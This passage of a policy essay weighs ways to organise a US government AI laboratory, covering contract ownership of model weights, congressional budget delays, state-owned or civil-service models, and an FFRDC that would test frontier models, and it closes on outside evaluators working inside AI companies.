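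The contract would have to specify who owns the models. The usual terms for published research would be inadequate. In *AI Sovereignty* (2026), for example, a Sandia employee keeps the rights to the paper, while the government gets a permanent worldwide license to publish or reproduce it. This works for a paper that everyone wants to share, but the government would presumably want exclusive ownership of model weights, along with the training code and data that a later operator would need.

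The government's schedules would also be slow for an AI lab. The evaluation plan sets goals for a year, and the first contract lasts for five. The weapons laboratories have had to wait three to six months for Congress to approve larger transfers between parts of their budgets. In early 2026, jhallard estimated that US labs led Chinese ones by about seven months. If Congress funded training runs as separate budget lines, waiting for permission to move money between them could use up most of that lead. A single large appropriation would avoid this problem, but Congress would have to give up control it has usually wanted.

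Under the purchasing rules, an operator may not determine basic government policy, so the government could reserve for itself the decision to release a model. That term would be a clear improvement on the present situation, because in the dispute over Fable 5, officials, Anthropic and its cloud provider had no settled way to make that decision.

But the contract would give the government more power. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that a political appointee in charge of such a lab could become more powerful than any leader in history. Triad's contract wasn't written to address that danger. The paper calls for checks on the lab's leaders from the beginning, but leaves open how many people should have to approve major decisions.

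### Other ways to organize it

State ownership, as with the company that runs Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, might suit an existing AI company better. The US government could buy the company and leave its staff, customers and computing contracts in place. The company could keep selling its models, since the FFRDC rules would not apply, and the government could replace its leaders without holding a competition.

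In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim cites the Tennessee Valley Authority, which expanded public control over power in the 1930s, as an American precedent. But a power company sells much the same product every year, while an AI lab has to keep inventing a better one. A government-owned company would also have trouble replacing the shares that AI companies give their employees. It would save the operator's fee, but on a budget of $10 billion a year that is at most about 2 percent of costs, which would not make up for the lack of shares.

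A lab run by civil servants would give the government the most direct control and remove an operator with its own interests, but it would be the worst at recruiting. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* says that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap on most government pay, and senior researchers at least five times the cap. Congress could raise the cap for one lab, as it let the military try special personnel rules in the 1990s, but closing a gap this large would require a very unusual exception.

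The federation proposes a more modest institution, an FFRDC that would test models but not build frontier ones. A small version would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. A larger one might resemble Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million. The federation thinks some researchers would accept lower pay for the freedom to publish and work on basic questions. That is plausible, since some already leave industry for universities, but a lab doing mostly secret work could not offer the same freedom.

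The proposal for a testing lab fits the laboratories' record best. Companies would have less reason to hide their methods from a lab that could not compete with them. The government would not have to take over a workforce or a customer base, and it could more easily replace an operator that performed poorly. Los Alamos hosts OpenAI's models for secret work, and the weapons laboratories have helped companies test for nuclear and biological dangers, so the laboratories already have some of the necessary experience.

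A testing lab would still take time to set up. New FFRDCs have needed about 12 to 18 months, and the companies would release several generations of models in that time. The lab would also have no power to stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model, so a regulator would have to act on its findings.

Testing finished models would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either, because the attack happened during an evaluation. Preventing it would have required someone watching inside the company. In September, the leading developers signed an accord at the White House in which they agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their labs, according to Townhall. The accord is voluntary, so a company could still refuse to show evaluators its most sensitive work.
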